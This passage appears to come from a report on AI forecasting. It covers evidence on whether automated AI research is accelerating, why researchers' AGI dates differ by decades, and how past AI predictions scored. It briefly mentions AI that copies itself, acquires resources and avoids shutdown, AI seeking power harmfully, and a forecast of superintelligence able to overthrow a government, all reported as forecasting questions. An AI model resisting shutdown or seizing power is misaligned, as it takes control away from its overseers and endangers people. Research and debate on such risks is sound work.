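The best reply is that people can learn a profession without millions of examples, so AI might be able to as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its test scores might develop the ability to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Its progress could then spread quickly to other fields. But even an AI that needed only a tenth as much experience as a person would have to get that experience, and some of it takes years.

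### AI research in 2026

The companies report rapid changes in how they do AI research, and every figure in this table is self-reported. The share that Claude "leads" comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the other figures.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
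| Anthropic | How much staff think Claude speeds up their work | About fourfold in the survey for Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | How often its AI made better research decisions than people | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that goes to AI coding for its own staff | Up 100-fold in the six months before July 2026 |

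People still supervised the quarter of Anthropic's research that AI reportedly led, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who was leading. If "leads" has its usual meaning, the company is well on the way to automating its research, but it also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI said its "research intern" still relied on people to set priorities. Both companies have shown that AI can do much of the work of AI research, but the explosion argument requires AI to do all of it, including choosing what to work on.

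Measures closer to actual progress show smaller gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code and felt about four times as productive, but METR found the company improving its models only about twice as fast. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that eight times as much code would produce much less than eight times as much progress, because some of the code has little value and some of the time saved is just spent waiting longer for experiments.

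An outside trial had less favorable results for AI as an independent researcher. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have judged other answers to their own questions too harshly. Still, the result is what one would expect if AI's execution is improving faster than its taste.

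Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume a returns-to-research ratio of 1, so the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per point.

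They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

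They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. Correcting for this would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more. The assumed ratio makes the biggest difference. A ratio of 2 instead of 1, at the top of Eth and Davidson's range, would lower the threshold to about 8%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. A ratio of 0.5 would raise the threshold to about 31%.

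METR's report came two months after this calculation but doesn't replace it, because Anthropic was still adding chips and staff at the time. Such a speed-up could level off at twice the old pace or be the start of an explosion. Naam sees little sign of an explosion in OpenAI's real research tasks, but neither his few months of data nor METR's report can settle whether one has begun.

The companies could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing more about how they do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast software efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most useful test would be to give some research teams a new model and others the previous one. If the new model scored one ECI point higher and the teams using it got 15% more research done than the others,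 the loop would have reached the threshold.

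## Why academic researchers and technologists judge the same evidence differently

Academic researchers, forecasters and technologists can all read the same benchmark results and use the same released models, but their predicted dates for AGI are decades apart. Each date below is the year by which the person or group sees a 50% chance of AGI, unless the table gives another probability.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Condition | Collected |
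|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI: every task, including physical ones | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | FAOL: every occupation | 2098 | None | December 2024 |
| LEAP experts | LEAP's AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | LEAP's AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
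| AI safety leaders | Over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 | None stated | February 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | First general AI system | November 2030 | None | October 2026 |
| AI company leaders | AGI, not clearly defined | 2027 to 2030 (no probability given) | None stated | Early 2025 |
| Erdil, of Google DeepMind | Full automation | 2040 | None stated | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AGI: beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Nobody deliberately slows development | November 2026 |
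| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three by November 2027 | Nobody slows development | November 2026 |

The range for company leaders comes from 80,000 Hours, which found no group of experts without some weakness as a source of AGI dates.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

People who disagree about AI may disagree about several things at once. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD business school working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Definitions affect the predicted date, though moral premises shouldn't. One way to estimate the effect of definitions is to adjust the late forecasts so that they address roughly the same question as Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is 50%, so 2028 fairly summarizes their view.

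| After allowing for | AI Impacts' researchers | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published date) | 2042 | 2050 |
| The condition | 2042 | 2057 |
| The framing | 2037 | 2057 |
| The milestone | 2034–2036 | 2049–2057 |
| The age of the data | 2026–2036 | 2047–2057 |
| Years still separating them from 2028 | 0–8 | 19–29 |

LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and without that condition it is about 2057. LEAP's panelists also had to allow for wars, regulation and voluntary pauses, while Lifland and colleagues set deliberate slowdowns aside. This difference makes the real disagreement smaller than the gap between their dates, by an unknown amount.

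Lifland and colleagues frame the question as the year when a given probability is reached. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who answered under that framing put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years off, compared with 24 for the combined sample. The same ratio would shorten the newest answer from 18 years to about 13.

HLMI and LEAP's AGI are different milestones. HLMI includes physical work. One respondent in the survey of AI safety leaders would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, but one person's answer is very weak evidence. LEAP leaves out physical work, but its AGI must be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. If AI could first do the work at 100 times the permitted cost, and prices then fell by a factor of five to ten each year, the cost limit alone would add two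 to three years. The table allows up to five more years for the panel to agree. It makes no adjustment for skill, although beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

AI Impacts' newest survey is older than LEAP's, so its respondents have had more time to change their forecasts. AI Impacts' forecast date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months before that survey. At that pace, it would have moved another eight years earlier by November 2026, and LEAP's would have moved two. But either group's forecast may not have changed since its survey.

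These adjustments are rough and probably overlap. Applying all of them in full would put HLMI in 2026, which is clearly wrong. Even so, differences in the questions and the age of the data account for at least six, and possibly all, of the 14 years between AI Impacts' researchers and the modellers. They account for at most three of the 22 years between the modellers and LEAP's experts, so about two decades of that gap seem to be real disagreement.

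The gap isn't simply one between academics and technologists, since LEAP's mixed panel gives later dates than AI Impacts' publishing researchers.

Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by putting the same questions about the American economy to academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2027 would probably have forecast faster growth, so the typical company employee seems not to have shared Kokotajlo's expectations, at least before the paper appeared in March 2026. But a large minority of employees could have shared them without changing the median, and AI could advance quickly inside companies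 before it affected the economy.

People within one group can disagree just as widely. In 2025, LEAP asked its panelists to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert said 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues, but Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts said about 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. Panelists with high estimates often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one. Those with low estimates mostly didn't mention it, or dismissed companies' claims. All of them had access to the statement, but they disagreed about how much weight to give it, since the speaker was well informed but also had something to sell.

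### What researchers said in interviews

Field and colleagues compared academics and company staff more directly by interviewing 25 people. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Staff at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Researchers who had left the companies were divided.

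Both sides took the subject seriously. Only two of the 25 people in the study clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen also raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least seven of those sixteen worked outside academia.

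They also largely agreed about what AI would find difficult. Fifteen of them distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that AI would struggle to produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will be groundbreaking. But a professor described much of AI research as a huge search through design choices, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Both are academics, so the type of employer can't explain their disagreement.

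The study is too small and too selective to measure opinion in either group. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, and most of those they invited didn't take part. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers or workshops on related subjects, so the academics probably knew more about self-improving AI than their peers do. One researcher working alone created the categories for the answers, so nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Anthropic's model Claude classified the transcripts for the charts that compare employers. With only seven company staff and nine academics, two or three different classifications could noticeably change the comparison.

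Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. According to its summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, but in the results, only half of the 20 people with a clear view expected this.

### Seeing unreleased systems

Staff at AI companies use new models before anyone else. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that staff also remember how fast the systems improved, and which objections from two or four years earlier turned out to be false. If access is the main reason they expect AGI early, outsiders' forecasts should move closer to theirs when outsiders see the same evidence.

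Lifland and colleagues did change their forecasts in this way after METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models. Erdil is an exception, because he works at Google DeepMind but still expects full automation around 2040. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though he doesn't work at an AI lab.

Access also seems too small an advantage to explain a twenty-year gap. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. Between AI Impacts' last three surveys, researchers' dates for HLMI moved five to thirteen years earlier every fourteen months. At that rate, company staff who changed their minds six months before everyone else would give dates about two to six years earlier. If companies stopped releasing their best systems, the advantage would grow, and outsiders would find it harder to check what staff claimed to have seen.

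First-hand experience can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those early-2025 tools are long out of date, but the trial shows that people can use AI every day and still misjudge how much it helps.

### Who joins the companies

Some of the company staff said "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the frontier companies. People who expect AGI soon have good reason to work where they think it will happen, and people who don't may prefer a university. If so, company staff already expected AGI soon before they were hired.

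Kokotajlo's career is consistent with this. He left OpenAI in 2024, and his dates are still among the earliest. LeCun's is not, because he was Meta's chief AI scientist while arguing that larger language models alone would never reach human level. (A company may of course hire a famous sceptic because he is famous.)

Self-selection explains where people with early AGI dates work, but not why they came to believe those dates or why their views change together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the published forecasts of prominent individuals. In 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The members of a fixed group would not change direction together like this unless they were responding to the same events or to each other.

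### Commercial motives

A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise enormous sums every year, so they need to manage investors' expectations. More sceptical participants thought this encouraged companies to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues add that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often those spending the most, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A firm might spend heavily even if it had doubts, because it could be ruined if a rival reached AGI first.

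Commercial interest easily explains Greg Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, since he made it as the company launched a product. It is harder to explain the interviews this way, because Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous. Company staff therefore had little to gain by impressing investors, yet most still saw a clear path. They may sincerely believe something that also helps their careers, and anonymity doesn't remove that bias.

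Commercial pressure should also push AGI forecasts toward earlier dates. Yet in 2025, while AI companies still needed money, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts to later dates. Although they don't work for an AI company, their reputations are now closely tied to early dates, so they too had something to lose by making that change.

A Chinese professor in the study described China's AI companies as focused on applications and making money, with little interest in an intelligence explosion. If he is right, companies can be as commercial as Silicon Valley's without sharing their expectations. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the explosion rather than the date of AGI. On timing, AI Impacts' respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did.

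### Academic caution and old disappointments

Academics also have incentives to sound skeptical. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being seen as crackpots, and a company researcher thought academics could lose funding over it. Such pressure would make academics say less than they believe. It might also stop them from thinking about the question at all, and another student doubted that most AI researchers ever do.

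Some academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton, make bold claims anyway, though an eminent scientist risks much less by doing so than a student does. LEAP's superforecasters are stronger evidence that academic culture isn't the main reason for late dates. They are outside academia and don't need to please peer reviewers, and LEAP rewards them for accuracy, but their median date is still 2047.

Academics in the interviews also traced their scepticism to decades of broken promises about AI. Ramón López de Mántaras, who remembers many of them, called the current talk of AGI a marketing strategy. But Hinton lived through the same disappointments without becoming as sceptical. If remembering them made researchers much more sceptical, those with longer careers should also predict later dates for AGI. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between career length and predicted dates.

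It is also reasonable to argue that earlier failures are a poor guide to the present because the current attempt is far bigger, although its size doesn't show that it will succeed. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues calculate that large technology firms now spend more than a hundred times that amount on AI infrastructure every year.

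### AI trends and older technologies

People also start from different comparisons. Many technologists extend recent trends in AI. Others ask how long earlier technologies took to change the world. American factories, for example, did not show productivity gains across whole sectors until two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users in two months. Someone who starts from electricity will see ChatGPT's growth as a quick beginning to a long process, while someone who starts from AI trends will see it as evidence that the old delays no longer apply.

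If this is the cause, the groups should agree about measurements in the near future and disagree about what follows from them, which is what LEAP's answers show. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expect even faster progress on long software tasks than experts do, but they still put AGI in 2047. Samotsvety's forecasters provide a more direct test, because several of them switched from general rules about new technologies to thinking through AI progress itself, and the group's dates moved earlier. (The change of method may not deserve all the credit, since they had also seen newer systems by then.)

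Ord is an exception among people who study AI trends closely, because he expects progress to slow down. Extending a trend gives an early date for AGI only if the chosen trend continues, and Ord chose the rising cost of computing power.

The choice of comparison fits more cases than any other explanation, including the superforecasters, whose views aren't explained by access, self-selection or academic culture. But it mostly describes the disagreement, because it doesn't explain why one person trusts AI trends and another trusts the history of electricity. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the field has no shared standard for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone may not lead its members to agree.

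The available data can't separate the effects of access, self-selection and commercial motives, because all three would lead company staff to predict early dates for AGI. Tracking the same people's forecasts as they change jobs would be more informative.

| Main cause of early dates | After joining a company | After leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased systems | Date moves earlier | Little change at first; later depends on what the public learns |
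| Self-selection | No change | No change |
| Commercial motives | Date moves earlier | Date moves later, especially after selling any shares |

The AGI dates Kokotajlo forecast after leaving OpenAI are some evidence against commercial motives as an explanation, but he is one person, and the four former employees whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided. Nobody recorded what those four believed before they joined. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it may record some panelists' views before and after they change jobs. But its first surveys included only 20 panelists from the leading AI companies, so probably too few will change jobs to settle the question.

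### Whether exchanging arguments closes the gap

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which two groups with opposing views on AI tried to find out why they disagreed. They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The project is good evidence about whether long discussion brings opposing views closer together, but it didn't compare academics with company staff.

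*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of a project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The project hardly changed either group's estimates of the risk. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to something outside the project, the greater attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

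Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations, where scholars work with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had done this reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together, but no one can run an experiment to test claims about the year 2100.

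The two groups did not disagree about whether very capable AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains that require thinking. The disagreement was about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. (The question is partly about who holds power, so the 405 years between them don't measure a difference in AI's abilities alone.)

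Some of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and that a long tail of tasks might still need people. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the argument for an intelligence explosion.

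Both sides named evidence that would change their minds:

- The sceptics wanted real demonstrations more than theory. They would worry more if AI helped to develop lethal technologies or sought power in harmful ways.
- The concerned group's most important questions were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They would also worry less if years of progress passed without AI developing certain dangerous abilities.

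The question that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The effect would be small because neither side's view depended mainly on that answer. For example, a sceptic with a forecast of 1% might rise only to 3.4% if AI were found to have these abilities, or fall to 0.4% if it were not.

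Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered little to either side, so new benchmark records may do less to settle arguments about AI than people expect. Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues might have noticed something important, but it can also make a small circle seem better informed than it is. The changes of mind that followed METR's report on Anthropic carry this risk.

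The disagreement about timing should be easier to settle than the one about catastrophe, because the earliest forecast dates are so soon. An AI that outperforms top experts by 2030 would count against the forecast of LEAP's superforecasters, who expected a much easier milestone in 2047, and the lack of one would count against that of Lifland and colleagues.

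## How far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody can yet check an AGI forecast against the arrival of AGI, so any judgement about the dates has to rest on indirect evidence. Sarma and colleagues give this lack of resolved forecasts as one reason for calling the field's methods immature. A trustworthy forecaster should be well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and should have a good record on similar questions. The forecaster's answers should also be consistent with one another and shouldn't change when only the wording of the question does.

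AI Impacts' respondents do badly on the last two counts, since their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are decades apart and their HLMI date depends heavily on how the question is framed. Calibration and past record are easier to test, because researchers, forecasters and technologists have all made shorter-range predictions about AI whose dates have already passed.

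### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy over many forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. A perfect score is 0. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random gives about 0.33 (Levermore, 2023).

Suppose three people forecast the same ten tasks, and AI then manages three of them.

| Forecast | Calibration | Brier score |
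|---|---|---|
| 30% for every task | Perfect: 3 of 10 happen | 0.21 |
| 60% for five tasks, 0% for the other five | Perfect: 3 of the 5 happen, and none of the others | 0.12 |
| 100% for the same five tasks, 0% for the others | Poor: only 3 of the 5 happen | 0.20 |

The first person is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which tasks AI will manage. The second has some idea and so scores better. The third picks the same tasks as the second but is so overconfident that their score is hardly better than the first person's. A middling Brier score can therefore come from poor calibration or from failing to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

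### What AI researchers predicted

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible for AI. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had done ten of them, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27; he gives both figures) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

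The researchers were right about the overall pace, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, because ten out of 32 is 31%, would also have scored 0.21. On the other hand, when Levermore shuffled the researchers' forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that they did know something about the order. (He shuffled them only once.)

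His method also made the researchers look more cautious than they were. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, and the date he was checking fell between the two, he entered 10% rather than a figure in between. Six of the 24 tasks he entered at 10% were achieved, which looks like excessive caution, but some of it comes from this rounding down.

The score also depends on one man's judgments. It was 0.19 until he changed his mind about two tasks, according to the version of the post from Rethink Priorities, the research group he worked for. The change in the score came entirely from his decision about whether AI could explain its moves in a computer game. The other task, beating the best StarCraft players, could not have affected the score because the researchers' forecast for it counted as 50%, which adds the same amount whether or not the event happens.

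In June 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly*, relying partly on three judges. He found that the researchers' median dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one task clearly fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

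The 2022 predictions were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks by mid-2023, all before the median predicted date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Some had happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, and the judges agreed that this settled the poker task, but the 2022 respondents expected it in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and completed five more tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

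It means little that no task came late, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. In mid-2023, only early arrivals could have shown up. The eight big surprises are better evidence. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have arrived before the date to which they gave a 10% chance. (The tasks are not independent, though, since one product was responsible for five of them.)

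Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded right for a hard but solvable problem, and that this number happened to be correct in 2016. His table supports this somewhat, since 15 of the 32 tasks have a median date exactly ten years after the 2016 survey. A forecaster who learned nothing new between 2016 and 2022 should have kept the same dates, while one who always answered "in ten years" would have moved them later by six years. The typical date moved later by three years, halfway between the two.

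Alexander's grading is no more reliable than Levermore's. He counts transcribing speech and producing a new video from a different angle as achieved when he scores the 2016 predictions, but not when he scores the 2022 ones.

Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of the 2023 predictions, and most of them are not yet due. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The predicted dates for the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Because 14 months had also passed between the surveys, the remaining wait for a task that had been about six years away shrank by roughly a third, about the same proportion as for HLMI.

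### Tournaments, the LEAP panel and Metaculus

Skilled forecasters have also underestimated AI on tests. In mid-2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which they predicted the best AI scores for a year later. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and AI scored 68%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they expected about 13% and AI scored 50%.

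The miss on MATH depended on the deadline. The paper with the 50% result came out one day before it, and until then the best published score was about 7%. With a deadline two days earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They had also predicted 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecast for a single date can look good or bad by chance.

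The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related developments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI questions with the institute, says participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion in teams. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

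By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
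| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four errors are not independent, because all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably have underestimated all four results.

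Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

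The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So it would be wrong to correct AI forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

LEAP, the institute's newer panel, is also starting to build a track record. Its experts have already underestimated AI progress on hard programming problems. They forecast a score of 14% for 2026, but AI has reached 33%.

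The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best value was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast implied one doubling every seven months, but the best value on METR's chart doubled in under three weeks. Part of their mistake was underestimating models that already existed, since Anthropic had built Mythos before METR added it to the chart.

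Metaculus has a longer record. Metaculus reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions with a numerical answer, and found that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. Alexander cites an outside analysis with a similar result. There, Metaculus improved on a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all its yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 points on those about AI. So its AI forecasts contained real information, though less than its others. (Metaculus may also ask harder questions about AI.)

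The site's AGI dates have been much less stable than that record might suggest. After GPT-3, forecasters cut about 20 years from their date for weakly general AI. They then added about 15 back for no clear reason, and cut them again in April 2022 after papers that Alexander thinks mostly confirmed what people already believed.

### Scenarios and company predictions

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and at first put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which means a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. It later raised this to about 75%, or 16 months. That is a fairly good result for a scenario that many readers considered absurdly fast, although the group graded itself. The result is also weak evidence of calibration, because a scenario is one detailed story, and the group could have been right to think it the most likely one even if events had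 turned out differently.

Company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, so the predictions can be marked right or wrong but not given a Brier score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks some of the best-known ones this way, and had settled five of them by 4 September 2026.

| Who | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Missed |
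| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Correct |

Of the five predictions, the only correct one came from someone who doesn't run an AI company. But one in five is not a meaningful success rate, because the site deliberately picks the boldest predictions, and these fail more often than modest ones. The site also relies on AI models to check its verdicts. By its own measurements, OpenAI met a less dramatic target, which was to have an AI research intern by September 2026.

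Some verdicts are also open to dispute. Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marked him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that AI had not replaced radiologists, which is a question about adoption, not about how well AI reads scans. Hinton did also say that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which was clearly bad advice.

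*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, is a more useful example because he gave probabilities and then scored himself. His Brier score was 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that some part of the field was "hot". Listening to company leaders is much like relying on a few enthusiastic experts.

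### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

Predictions that AI will soon match people are almost as old as the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines had not reached that milestone by 1985, and it is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, so the evidence that expertise doesn't help here is weaker than people often claim.

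According to a related joke, Platt's law, forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Alexander thinks thirty years is attractive because it is soon enough to interest the audience but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. AI Impacts' respondents have not followed the law. Their estimate of the time until HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey.

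The famous failed predictions of AGI all gave dates that were too early, because nobody can show that a date was too late until AGI exists. For particular abilities, some predicted dates have already proved too late. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used to think that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and Planned Obsolescence quotes him saying that recent progress "completely caught me off guard". We can conclude from this history that confident experts can be wrong by decades, but not whether today's dates are more likely to be too early or too late.

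### From short-range errors to AGI dates

Researchers and forecasters have underestimated AI on one test after another, but this only partly supports the conclusion that their AGI dates are too late. Compared with what researchers expected in 2016, progress was faster in language and programming but slower in games and robotics. The surprises have come from the fastest areas, such as mathematics, while HLMI requires every task, including physical ones like wiring a house, so its date depends on the slowest area.

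The argument is stronger against LEAP's date because LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work. Much of that work is language and programming, where forecasters have been too cautious. A panelist who has repeatedly underestimated progress should probably expect AGI somewhat sooner than before. How much sooner depends on how far success on tests carries over to jobs, which the forecasting record doesn't show.

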